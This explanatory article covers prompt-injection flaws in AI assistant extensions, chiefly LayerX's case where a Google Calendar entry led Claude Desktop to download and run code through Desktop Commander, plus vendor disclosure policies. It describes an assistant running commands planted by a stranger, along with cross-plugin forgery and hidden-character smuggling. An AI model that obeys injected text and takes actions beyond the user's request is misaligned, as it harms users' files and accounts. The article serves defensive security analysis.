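# Security flaws in third-party extensions for AI assistants, and how vendors decide whether to fix them

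## How extensions let an AI assistant act on a computer

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. A model on its own can describe how to move a meeting but cannot move it. Products such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can act through tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model requests them. A tool might create a calendar event or save a file. An extension is an add-on that gives an assistant new tools. Vendors also call extensions plugins, connectors or skills, and many come from outside companies or individuals.

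An assistant with these tools also reads text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that such text can influence how the assistant uses its tools, and in the worst cases can make it run a program on the user's computer. Vendors have fixed some of the reported flaws, fixed others late or only partly, and declined to fix the rest, saying the product was working as designed. Judging a case requires knowing what each piece of software did and on whose authority.

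### One request from start to finish

Many assistants now connect to their extensions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When the MCP project released its current version in July 2026, it reported that its main developer kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some of those downloads come from automated software builds, so the figure is better evidence of how widely developers use MCP than of the number of users.

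Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. For each extension, the host creates a client, which maintains one connection to an MCP server, the program that offers the tools. Despite the name, an MCP server often runs on the user's own laptop. A local server usually uses the STDIO transport, in which the application starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the channels that command-line programs use. Researchers and Anthropic later disagreed about this design. A remote server runs on another company's machines and communicates over HTTP.

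Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers gives the example request, "Can you write a poem and save it to my desktop?" Before the user types it, Claude Desktop has already read a configuration file, started the filesystem server named in it, and requested the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-English description and a schema for the arguments. The application merges the entries from every connected server into one registry that the model can access.

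The model now generates the poem and a structured request that specifies a file-creating tool, a location, and the text to save. So far the model has only produced text, and no file has been saved. The application intercepts the request.

At this point the application either asks the user or goes ahead. In the guide, Claude Desktop displays the operation and waits for approval, but the protocol does not guarantee this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically. It recommends that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call, but mandates no particular way of involving the user. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from with good reason. Some products also let people decide in advance whether a tool needs approval. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins,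 skills, and hooks* describes a managed edition of Claude Desktop in which an administrator can set a tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". Whether a prompt appears therefore depends on the product, the tool and the settings, and a claim that "the user approved it" needs checking against all three.

Once the call goes through, the server writes the file. The operating system handles this like any other program saving a document. The server then returns a short text reporting success, and the application adds it to the conversation. The model either uses that text to write a reply or requests another tool, in which case the cycle repeats without further input from the user.

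Most of the trouble in later cases starts when a tool's result goes back to the model. The server's own code wrote the result when the tool saved a poem, but the result of fetching a web page or a calendar entry contains whatever a stranger wrote there, and the model's next choice of tool depends on that text.

### What a bundle contains and whose privileges it has

To install a local server, users once had to edit a configuration file by hand and install any missing software. In 2025 Anthropic introduced desktop extensions, which install with a double-click. A desktop extension is a zip archive ending in .mcpb (formerly .dxt) that contains a local MCP server, the libraries it depends on and a manifest.json file. The manifest lists the extension's name, author and tools, the settings the user must supply and what the server needs to run. The server can be Node.js code, Python code or a compiled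 program. If it needs a password or access key, Claude Desktop keeps the secret in the operating system's secure storage and passes it to the server at launch. In November 2025 the MCP project announced that it was taking over the format from Anthropic, and compared it with the packages that browsers and code editors use for add-ons (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Users can install extensions from a directory that Anthropic reviews or from a file obtained elsewhere. According to Anthropic's support pages, directory extensions update automatically by default, so the code may later differ from what the user installed. Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* describes an installation screen where users review an extension's details and permissions before granting them.

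The manifest describes the server but does not restrict what it can do. According to the guide to local servers, a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The filesystem server accepts a list of folders to work in, but the server's own code has to enforce that list, so a badly written server could access files outside it. Anthropic tells corporate customers that desktop extensions automatically use existing single sign-on and browser sessions, so a local extension can also inherit the user's logins.

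LayerX, a browser-security company, based its criticism of Claude Desktop on this point. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* contrasts desktop extensions with Chrome extensions, which run inside a sandbox. The browser or operating system enforces a sandbox to limit which files, devices and connections a program can reach, whatever its code attempts. LayerX writes that desktop extensions run outside any sandbox "with full system privileges". The lack of a sandbox is consistent with the MCP project's own documentation, but "full system privileges" is an overstatement, because extensions have the permissions of the user's account, and an ordinary account is not an administrator's. This difference may offer little protection, since most people's documents, photographs and saved logins are accessible from their ordinary account.

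The table sets a local server beside two neighbours with which people easily confuse it. Individual products vary, particularly in the middle row.

| Setting | Can read | Can change | Can execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser extension | Pages on the sites the user has allowed, plus browser data such as open tabs if it has that permission | The content and behaviour of those pages | Its own scripts inside the browser; programs on the computer only through a separately installed helper |
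| Assistant that lives in the browser | Pages the user can open, including webmail and other accounts with an active login | Whatever the user could change on those sites by clicking and typing | Actions on web pages; normally no programs outside the browser |
| Unsandboxed local MCP server | Any file the user's account can open | Any file or setting the user's account can alter | Any program the user could start |

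An assistant in the browser probably poses less risk to the computer itself than a local server does. But for someone who works mostly in webmail and online documents, the browser holds most of what an attacker would want. Browsers have extensive protections to stop code on one site from reading pages on another. An assistant that reads both sites for the user can carry information from one to the other without breaking any browser rule.

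Because local servers are powerful, the MCP project has set rules for the applications that launch them. An earlier MCP proposal warned that one-click installers could run embedded commands without showing them to anyone. Under the project's *Security Best Practices*, an application with one-click setup MUST now display the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and obtain explicit approval. Running the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges is a SHOULD. The decision to require consent but only recommend containment shapes much of the later argument between researchers and vendors.

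### Why a stranger's text can steer the tools

Older software is built to keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the command through one channel and the customer's name through another, so even if the name spells out a command, the database stores it as a name. A language model instead receives the system's rules, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of text. Developers put markers around the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. Training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the page but doesn't rule it out, and an attacker can keep rewording them until something works.

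A developer also cannot strip out everything that resembles an instruction, because users often want the assistant to follow instructions it finds. For example, a user might reasonably ask it to "read the setup guide and install the program" or "do the first thing on my list". An honest setup guide and a hostile one can have nearly identical text. They differ in who wrote them and whether the user meant to trust that person, and the assistant cannot reliably determine either from the text.

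Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. The word "indirect" distinguishes this from attacks in which the person typing tries to talk the model out of its own rules. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's computer or contact with the assistant, since sending an invitation or publishing a page can be enough.

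The damage an injection can do depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only summarise, the injection produces a false summary. If one of its tools runs programs, the same injection can amount to remote code execution (RCE), which means that an outsider can run programs of their choice on someone else's computer. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when it needs no click or approval from the victim at the time. The term comes from attacks on phones that succeed as soon as a message arrives, and it fits assistants less well. LayerX applied it to a case where the user had first typed an ordinary request about their calendar, and people disagree about whether such a request counts as interaction.

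Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for a point where a system should check data or commands before acting on them. LayerX places the missing boundary between extensions, where text from a calendar can reach a tool that runs code. In its reply to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic said that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the boundary. On that view, text that moves between two extensions the user has enabled does not cross a trust boundary.

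### Malice, bugs and combinations

The simplest danger to understand is a malicious extension, whose author hides harmful code in the server or a harmful startup command in the configuration. The code runs with the user's permissions as soon as the application launches it, whatever the model does. Red Hat says that an attacker who can modify the source code of any MCP component can compromise its users, so the libraries inside a legitimate extension are targets too. Reviewing extensions before listing them, signing them, and removing malicious ones from the directory all help, as they do for phone apps.

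Extensions written in good faith can still contain coding bugs. A developer might pass text from the model into a system command without checking it, or run a local server that a web page in the user's browser can reach. Such mistakes can be traced to a specific file, and the developer can correct them and ship a new version.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the danger comes from a combination of honest extensions that each work as advertised. For example, a programmer might install one extension that reads calendar entries and another that runs commands. If both are connected to the same model, a person who can write to the calendar may be able to get a command run. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic responded to a finding of this kind by saying that the targeted user must have installed the tools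 intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Even if that is accurate, a user who approved each tool separately may not have understood what the two could do together.

ChatGPT's first plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, ran on their developers' servers rather than users' computers, but researchers found bugs and dangerous combinations of plugins within a year. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT read a web page through one plugin, and instructions on the page made it call a second plugin that the user had not mentioned. He named this cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another. In another demonstration, he extracted private messages through a plugin with access to email. In March 2024 Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, published more conventional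 flaws. ChatGPT did not check that the person completing a plugin's installation had also started it, so an attacker could use a link to install a plugin in a victim's account. PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, did not properly authenticate users, which exposed victims' accounts on services such as GitHub. Some plugins would also send login credentials to an address that an attacker supplied. The companies fixed these bugs. OpenAI shut plugins down that spring in favour of custom GPTs, tailored versions of ChatGPT that call outside services through "actions", and in 2025 it added apps built on MCP.

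Researchers report such findings through a system that is older than AI assistants. A CVE is a public identifier for a single software vulnerability, which lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on its properties. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This system works well for a coding bug that one vendor can fix by patching one component, but poorly for a flaw that arises from a combination of non-malicious extensions. No component has malfunctioned, so the researcher and the vendor must first argue over whether there is a vulnerability that should get a CVE, and then over who is responsible for it.

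## The researchers' case: a calendar entry that ran code through Claude Desktop

On 9 February 2026, LayerX published an account of how a single Google Calendar entry had caused Claude Desktop to download and run a stranger's code. LayerX had privately reported the problem to Anthropic, which had declined to fix it. One of the two extensions involved read the calendar and the other ran the commands it received, and neither malfunctioned. The dispute is over whether Anthropic should have allowed output from the first to reach the second.

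### The demonstration

Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, looked for the most ordinary calendar entry that would lead to code running on the computer. His set-up combined Google Calendar with Desktop Commander, a local MCP server that runs commands for the assistant. The entry was titled "Task Management", and its text contained plain instructions to download a code project from a public repository and run the build file inside it. A build file is a list of commands that normally turns source code into a finished program, and the project's author chooses them. LayerX did not hide the text or use the coaxing phrases often found in prompt injections.

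The user asked Claude, in one sentence, to check the latest events and then "take care of it for me". After the calendar tool returned the entry, the model treated the two instructions in it as the task and called Desktop Commander, which ran the calls with the permissions of the user's account. Paz points out that a human assistant would have understood the request to be about scheduling.

The mistake happened at the model's step, and the later steps could not catch it. Desktop Commander accepted the commands because they came from Claude Desktop, and the operating system accepted them because the user's own software had issued them. By then, nothing in the commands showed that they had come from a calendar entry.

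Claude Desktop cannot do any of this when first installed. According to *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by Geordie, a company that specialises in governing AI agents, the calendar connector comes with the application but stays off until the user enables it and signs in to Google. Desktop Commander is separate software that the user must install and configure. The attacker also has to get the entry into the victim's calendar. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) describes the entry as an invitation, and the owner's Google settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears on the calendar before the owner accepts it. Finally, the victim has to make a request vague enough that running a build file could count as fulfilling it.

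LayerX says that the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but does not explain how it counted them. It gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, which other assessors dispute. The user figure is hard to interpret because the attack needs a particular pairing of tools on one machine, and LayerX does not say how many people had one. OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, goes further. It states that attackers can compromise more than 10,000 users' systems and classes the case as one that had directly led to harm. Underhill (2026), in *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*, reported no public evidence that anyone had used the attack.

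LayerX also writes that the entry triggers the attack "reliably", but does not give the number of attempts, the success rate or the model version. These details matter because a language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Geordie explained the mechanism without claiming to have run the attack, and the trade press relied on LayerX's account, so none of them published an independent reproduction. The general mechanism has better support. As Security Boulevard noted, the security firm Miggo had written a month earlier about calendar invitations that could make Google's Gemini leak private data.

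### Why LayerX holds Anthropic responsible

Paz argues that no legitimate task requires calendar data to pass automatically to a program that runs commands, unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Under this condition, a programmer could still keep a list of nightly jobs in a calendar and have the assistant run them, after approving the arrangement during setup. Asking for consent once seems a small burden, since without it anyone who can send an invitation may be able to run a program.

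A user who approves each extension separately has not consented to using them together, because each may be safe without the other. An extension that only reads the calendar cannot run code, and strangers cannot reach an extension that runs commands if the assistant reads only what the user types. Neither developer can warn about the combination on an installation screen, because neither knows what else the user has installed.

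The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of extensions. Ten extensions make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. If someone has six extensions that read outside text and then adds one that can run commands, they open six new routes from strangers to the command line. An automatic update could later open another route by adding a new tool to an old extension.

The burden on users is lighter than this arithmetic implies if they know that once an assistant can run commands, anything it reads can influence which commands it runs. A security engineer would know this, but someone who installed a calendar helper and, months later, a coding tool probably would not, and they wouldn't learn it from installing either one.

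Anthropic is in a better position to act than the extensions' developers. Every call from the model passes through Claude Desktop, so the application could stop a command there. The calendar extension's developer can't control what happens to the text after the extension returns it. The command runner receives a command with no record of what prompted it.

The argument for secure defaults is that a product should ship with its safest workable settings and let users loosen them. Many people never change a default, so the vendor's choice determines how most installations behave. Users can also correct an overly strict default more easily than an overly loose one. Someone who wants calendar entries to trigger commands will notice that they don't and can look for the setting, but someone who doesn't know the connection exists has no reason to look.

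Some outside commentators agreed with LayerX on this. Rock Lambros, chief executive of the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic could no longer say this is just how agents work, because it had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its programming assistant, and then shipped desktop extensions without it. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC also rejected the idea that such failures are unavoidable with autonomous agents, and blamed Anthropic's inexperience as a young company in an unfamiliar market.

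Anthropic's later writing partly supports the researchers' case. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarises the company's account of its containment methods, in which Anthropic argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution rather than relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. Since Anthropic holds this view in general, it needs a specific reason to exempt local extensions.

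Paz also told CSO Online that he had tested Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that they asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. The tests would be good evidence that asking is practical, but LayerX's report does not include them. Comet and Atlas are also browsers that normally cannot run programs outside themselves, so their tests may not have involved an equivalent choice. LayerX sells browser security, which gives it a commercial interest in such findings.

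### The confused deputy

Security engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to put debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

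Hardy called the compiler a deputy because it acted on authority that others had lent it. The system's owners had given it permission to write statistics, and the user had given it permission to write the user's output. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which permission it was using.

Claude Desktop fits this description closely. The person who wrote the calendar entry did not have permission to run commands on the victim's computer, but the assistant did, and the entry got it to use that permission on a stranger's behalf. Hardy's analysis explains how the system can fail badly even when every extension works as designed. It also weakens LayerX's claim that the flaw is notable because it is new. Geordie's *Technical Advisory* calls it a known class of risk, present wherever someone connects a similar pair of tools, whether by one-click installation or by hand. Conceding this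 does little harm to the researchers' case, because a vendor has less excuse for leaving the flaw open if engineers have understood the pattern since the 1980s.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a resource and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the trick would have failed because the user had none for the billing records. An equivalent assistant would give each instruction only the authority of its source, so that an instruction from the user could start a program but one from a calendar entry could not. This is difficult when the model reads both as one sequence, because nothing reliably marks which source led to the command it generates.

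The application cannot identify which words of a command came from the calendar, but it could apply a cruder rule and ask the user before running any command once it has added calendar text to the conversation. Lambros complained to CSO Online that Anthropic had left out a "confirmation gate" between the harmless data source and the privileged tool.

Geordie is sceptical that a good fix exists. It considers disabling autonomous chaining, separating the extensions' privileges, and building defences against prompt injection. Each, it argues, either removes what people want from the product or requires solving a problem that researchers have not solved. Geordie does not include a confirmation gate among these options, yet it goes on to recommend that code execution never be fully autonomous, and that operations carrying outside data into local execution be made visible or require approval. Roy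 Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta who now runs the AI company Oakie.ai, took a similar position in CSO Online. He said that nobody can "fix" agents chaining actions together, since that is their purpose, but that Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.

So two of the critics of LayerX's framing accept much of its remedy. But the remedy has drawbacks, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and Paz himself told CSO Online that a proper fix would take weeks and require a full redesign.

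### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and conditions its product is meant to withstand. The company described Claude Desktop's MCP integration as a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment. It said that users choose which servers to run and that the servers' access depends on the users' permissions. It also said the victim in LayerX's scenario must have intentionally installed both tools and allowed them to run without prompts. It recommended the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software. Jennifer Martinez, an Anthropic spokesperson, told CSO Online that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that the company, like the rest of the industry, is working on it.

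Geordie likens Desktop Commander to the add-ons and other tools that programmers install with full access to their own accounts, and the comparison has some force. If someone installs a program that executes commands and tells it not to ask first, most software makers would not call the consequences a vulnerability. But such programs ordinarily run commands from the user or a developer the user chose to trust, whereas the command in LayerX's demonstration came from someone the user had not chosen to trust.

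"Local development tool" also suggests a narrower audience than the one Anthropic has sought. Its *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* offers organisations "secure access" to local resources, internal systems and personal tools. An office worker whose employer adopted extensions on that description may have no development experience. According to Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a summary of an article in The Register, Anthropic also marketed the extensions as sandboxed. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic led some users to expect a protection that local MCP servers do not have by default.

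The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* gives another justification, which it attributes to LayerX. According to LayerX, Anthropic considered the behaviour consistent with a design that favours autonomy and cooperation between extensions, and thought a fix would make the assistant less useful. Anthropic may well believe this, but in its quoted replies it points to the user's choices and does not argue that calendar text should reach a command runner.

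LayerX has not said when it privately reported the problem to Anthropic. The disclosure date given in some write-ups, 9 February, is the day LayerX went public. Without the earlier date, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had months or a few days to consider the problem.

### Whether Claude Desktop asked first

CSO Online wrote that Anthropic did not dispute the facts, which is true of how the calendar entry led Claude Desktop to run a command, but not of the approval step. LayerX says the attack involved "no confirmation prompt", and Anthropic says the user must have switched the prompts off.

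Both statements can be true. If the tester had already told Claude Desktop to always allow Desktop Commander's tools, no prompt would have appeared during the attack, and LayerX would have correctly described what happened on the screen. Its report does not give the test machine's permission settings. Paz's remark to CSO Online that Claude's extensions may act "without consulting the user" implies that the product normally behaves this way, but he did not say that he had tested it with default settings.

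Third-party guides disagree about what those settings would have been. rkalani1's *Claude Desktop* lists three typical options for an extension's tools: always allow, ask for approval, or block. A course page from VIPS, which cites sources consulted in April 2026, says Claude Desktop asks for approval the first time each tool is used, asks again when a call looks suspicious, and lets users approve tools in advance. Spendesk, which offers its own Claude connector, tells customers that approval generally happens once per connector, after which all of its tools become available. None of these guides establishes how the February version behaved. The MCP project's guide to local servers, which shows Claude Desktop waiting for approval before it saves a file, fits the VIPS description better than Spendesk's.

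If the application asked for approval on first use, somebody at LayerX had probably approved the command runner at least once, and Anthropic's reply describes the test fairly. If connecting the extension was enough to approve its tools, "granted permission to run them without prompts" would mean little more than installing the extension, and LayerX's account would be closer to an ordinary user's experience. A recording of the attack on a fresh installation, including every approval, would show which is right.

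Even if Anthropic's version is correct, it doesn't answer LayerX's main objection. A user who lets Desktop Commander run without asking for permission has approved the tool, but Paz also wants approval for letting calendar content trigger it.

### Changes since February

In May 2026 Anthropic published an overview of how it contains Claude in several products. The programmer Simon Willison praised it for documenting sandboxes that vendors usually leave unexplained. According to Willison (2026), it covers the Claude.ai website, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks on the user's computer. Anthropic states in its help pages that shell commands and any code Claude writes in Cowork run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one.

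Local MCP servers, the kind LayerX used, run outside that protection. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the May post, Anthropic moved them out of Cowork's virtual machine, matching how Claude Desktop already handled them. The move accompanied a wider redesign after the virtual machine had failed to start and made Cowork unusable. If the summary is right, three months after LayerX's report Anthropic was still running local servers directly on the user's computer in Claude Desktop, and had begun doing the same in Cowork.

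Company administrators have more options than individual users. They can switch off desktop extensions or local MCP servers on the machines they manage, and they can restrict staff to an approved list of extensions. The approved-list feature was available by December 2025, so Anthropic did not introduce it in response to LayerX. Anthropic warns that the list does not protect against someone altering an extension's files after installation. The managed edition also has a setting that locks a tool to "ask", which is the closest option to what LayerX wants. If an administrator applies it to a tool that runs commands, users should see a prompt before every command, whether the command came from them or from a calendar entry.

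Anthropic's review of extensions offers little protection against this attack. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic as saying it "doesn't security-audit or manage any MCP server", and notes that an optional security scan for skills and plugins does not cover MCP servers. Even an audit of individual extensions might have passed both of the extensions in LayerX's case, since each worked as advertised.

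In November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that Anthropic was retiring Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Claude Desktop from a phone or browser. The change closed a different route of attack, in which a malicious browser extension could have used Dispatch to run code on the computer.

Akamai, which has since bought LayerX, republished the February report, including its original statement that the flaw appeared to be unfixed. The republished version does not indicate that anyone repeated the test. Still, none of the changes described above adds a check between a calendar and a tool that runs commands in an individual user's copy of Claude Desktop.

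## The vendors' case: expected behaviour and the limits of a threat model

Anthropic explained its refusal to LayerX in only a few sentences. The reasoning is older than AI assistants, and operating system makers also rely on it.

### A program that did its job

LayerX's calendar entry led to a build file, and build programs run any command they find in such a file. A programmer who downloads and builds a hostile project can lose everything in their account. Security researchers don't usually report this as a flaw in the build program, because it is meant to run those commands. A vendor can say the same of Desktop Commander, which the user installed to run commands. If a researcher calls it a bug that the extension did so, the vendor may fairly ask what the correct behaviour would have been, because a programmer can't implement a rule like "run only the commands the user would have wanted".

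Vendors define a vulnerability as a way to break a promise they have made about security. A company that stores files promises that one customer cannot open another's, so any way of doing so is a vulnerability. Where a vendor has made no promise, it may still want to reduce a risk, but its engineers have no standard for deciding when the problem is fixed. With prompt injection, for example, an attacker can always try another wording.

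If vendors treated every such wording as a separate flaw, reviewers with limited time would have to read many transcripts of someone manipulating a model, and would take longer to reach the one report about customers' files. Some fixes would also damage the product. If outside text could never influence a tool call, an assistant could not file an emailed invoice under the supplier's name, because the name comes from the email.

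The vendors' argument is good when the vendor has said in advance what it promises, but much weaker when the vendor decides that alone after reading the vulnerability report.

### How Microsoft draws the line in Windows

Since September 2018, Microsoft has published its rules for deciding which Windows flaws to fix. It asks whether a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough. If both are true, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise it considers the flaw for a later version of Windows, though it reserves the right to make exceptions. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, the company published the rules partly to set expectations about what it would fix.

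Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Its current list has ten. One stops ordinary programs from tampering with the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another separates users of the same computer, and a third keeps websites inside the browser's sandbox.

Microsoft also lists things that people mistake for security boundaries. An administrator who gains access to the kernel has not crossed a boundary, because administrators already control the machine. Microsoft separately classes User Account Control, the prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, as a "defense-in-depth" feature. It does not intend to issue security updates for User Account Control bypasses and pays no bounty for them.

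These rules support Anthropic on one point. None of the ten boundaries protects a user's documents from an ordinary program that the user has chosen to run, so a local extension that reads those documents would not count as a Windows flaw.

The vendors' case is weaker when a stranger wrote the calendar entry. Microsoft's first security boundary is the network, and its stated goal is that an unauthorised outsider cannot access or tamper with code and data on a customer's device. In LayerX's example, an outsider ended up running code on a user's device. A vendor could reply that the outsider did not break in but got an authorised program to run the code, much as a malicious attachment does harm only when the recipient opens it. But the recipient chooses to open the attachment, whereas LayerX's user had asked about their calendar.

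User Account Control is also an awkward precedent for vendors because Microsoft treats a consent prompt as a useful aid that may fail, and relies on security boundaries elsewhere. In its reply to LayerX, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic relied on the user's consent. A vendor that follows Microsoft's approach would need to say which barrier remains when the prompts are turned off.

Microsoft's default rule is also easy to misuse. Under this rule, components "are not considered boundaries unless explicitly named as such". That is reasonable in Microsoft's document, which names ten boundaries, but a vendor that adopted the rule without listing any could decline every report it received.

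Drawing up such a list is hard. In a talk introduced in Microsoft's *Technet Spotlight On Demand Video*, the Windows engineer Mark Russinovich explained that compatibility with existing applications and user experience both complicate the choice of boundaries. AI vendors have the same difficulty.

### What the AI vendors' policies cover

Many vendors run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports that meet published rules. In October 2023, Google accepted reports of prompt injections that were "invisible to victims" and changed the state of a victim's account or assets (Google, 2023). It also accepted reports of injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. It excluded jailbreaks, in which a person gets a model to produce forbidden content in their own session, and it would not pay for problems it already knew about.

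The same table appeared in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as they stood in March 2025. Those rules said that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", which in context is closer to a reason to accept reports than to refuse them. Google wrote that such features should usually stay available but need protections against exploitation at scale, and it offered between $100 and $13,337 for reports of abuse risks.

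On 6 October 2025 Google moved its AI rewards into a separate programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, because Google considered a bounty the wrong way to handle problems with content. Excluding all prompt injections would reverse the 2023 rules, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two that Google itself gave as examples of qualifying attacks. In one, injected text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes the assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

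The two accounts are consistent if Google judges an injection by its result. An injection that only changes what the model writes is a content problem, while one that alters or leaks a victim's data can earn a reward. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the highest base payment is $20,000 and that bonuses can raise it to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's admission that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear" before the change, though a researcher who saw only the new list of exclusions might still be confused.

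LayerX's attack started with a calendar entry and gave a stranger control over the victim's data, a result similar to that of the attacks for which Google offers its highest reward. The comparison is limited because Google's programme covers Google's AI products, and Desktop Commander came from an outside developer.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) records the wording of the other three companies' policies as of August 2025. OpenAI wrote that model security issues were "not well suited for bug bounty programs" because they could not be fixed directly as standalone flaws. It offered a separate reporting channel, without rewards. Anthropic said it would "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude, and had widened its bounty to cover attacks on its models' safeguards. Microsoft had a separate severity table for AI systems and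 had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust rewards.

Those three policies may have changed since. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes across 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025, so anyone citing a policy in a dispute should check which version applied when the researcher filed the report.

This wording rarely mentions third-party extensions. Among the nine vendors that most actively encouraged AI reports, Piao and colleagues counted 14 references to AI-enabled products or services as in scope, but only three to plugins or programming interfaces. A researcher who finds a flaw in a combination of extensions may therefore find no policy specifying which company should receive the report.

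### The study of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues also show how typical the large companies are. They compiled a list of 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market-research firm. They then searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and collected 168 documents. Two researchers independently classified 100 sample passages and agreed closely, and one of them then classified the rest.

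Researchers found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the vendors they examined, or 36%. Another 40% ran bounty programmes, and the rest accepted reports without paying or only listed a contact address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks.

The percentages for particular kinds of flaw are based on those few policies. The table shows how many policies explicitly included or excluded each kind.

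| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a system's security goals, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a confidential model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is therefore ten mentions out of fourteen. It doesn't show that 71% of AI vendors accept such reports, since most of the 264 have published nothing on the subject. Reversing two of the ten would lower the figure to 57%.

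Still, the pattern fits the vendors' argument. Policies nearly always accept flaws defined by a broken security goal, but less often accept those defined by a technique or a bad answer. The same attack can be described either way, so a researcher who reports "prompt injection in the calendar" may get a different response from one who reports the same flaw as "a stranger can run programs on a customer's computer".

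When vendors explained why they excluded AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility. GitHub wrote that it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. That is franker than "expected behaviour" because GitHub admits that there is a risk and that it has chosen to keep it.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 of them proactive because these vendors clarify in some way how researchers should report AI flaws. This group includes nine active supporters, among them Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but also OpenAI and seven others that send AI reports to an unpaid channel. The 115 silent vendors have not updated their policies for AI, but a vendor with a silent policy may still fix AI flaws. The company behind the code editor Cursor had no AI wording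 in its policy and still patched a prompt injection that led to code execution.

The remaining 103 are labelled "restrictive", but only seven of them explicitly reject AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no reporting channel. A reasoned threat model of the kind Anthropic cites is therefore rare, and a researcher is far more likely to encounter a vendor with no stated position.

### Google and the invisible text in Gemini

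Google's best-known refusal to fix a flaw concerned ASCII smuggling, researchers' term for hiding instructions in characters that people can't see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that most programs don't display but a language model can read.

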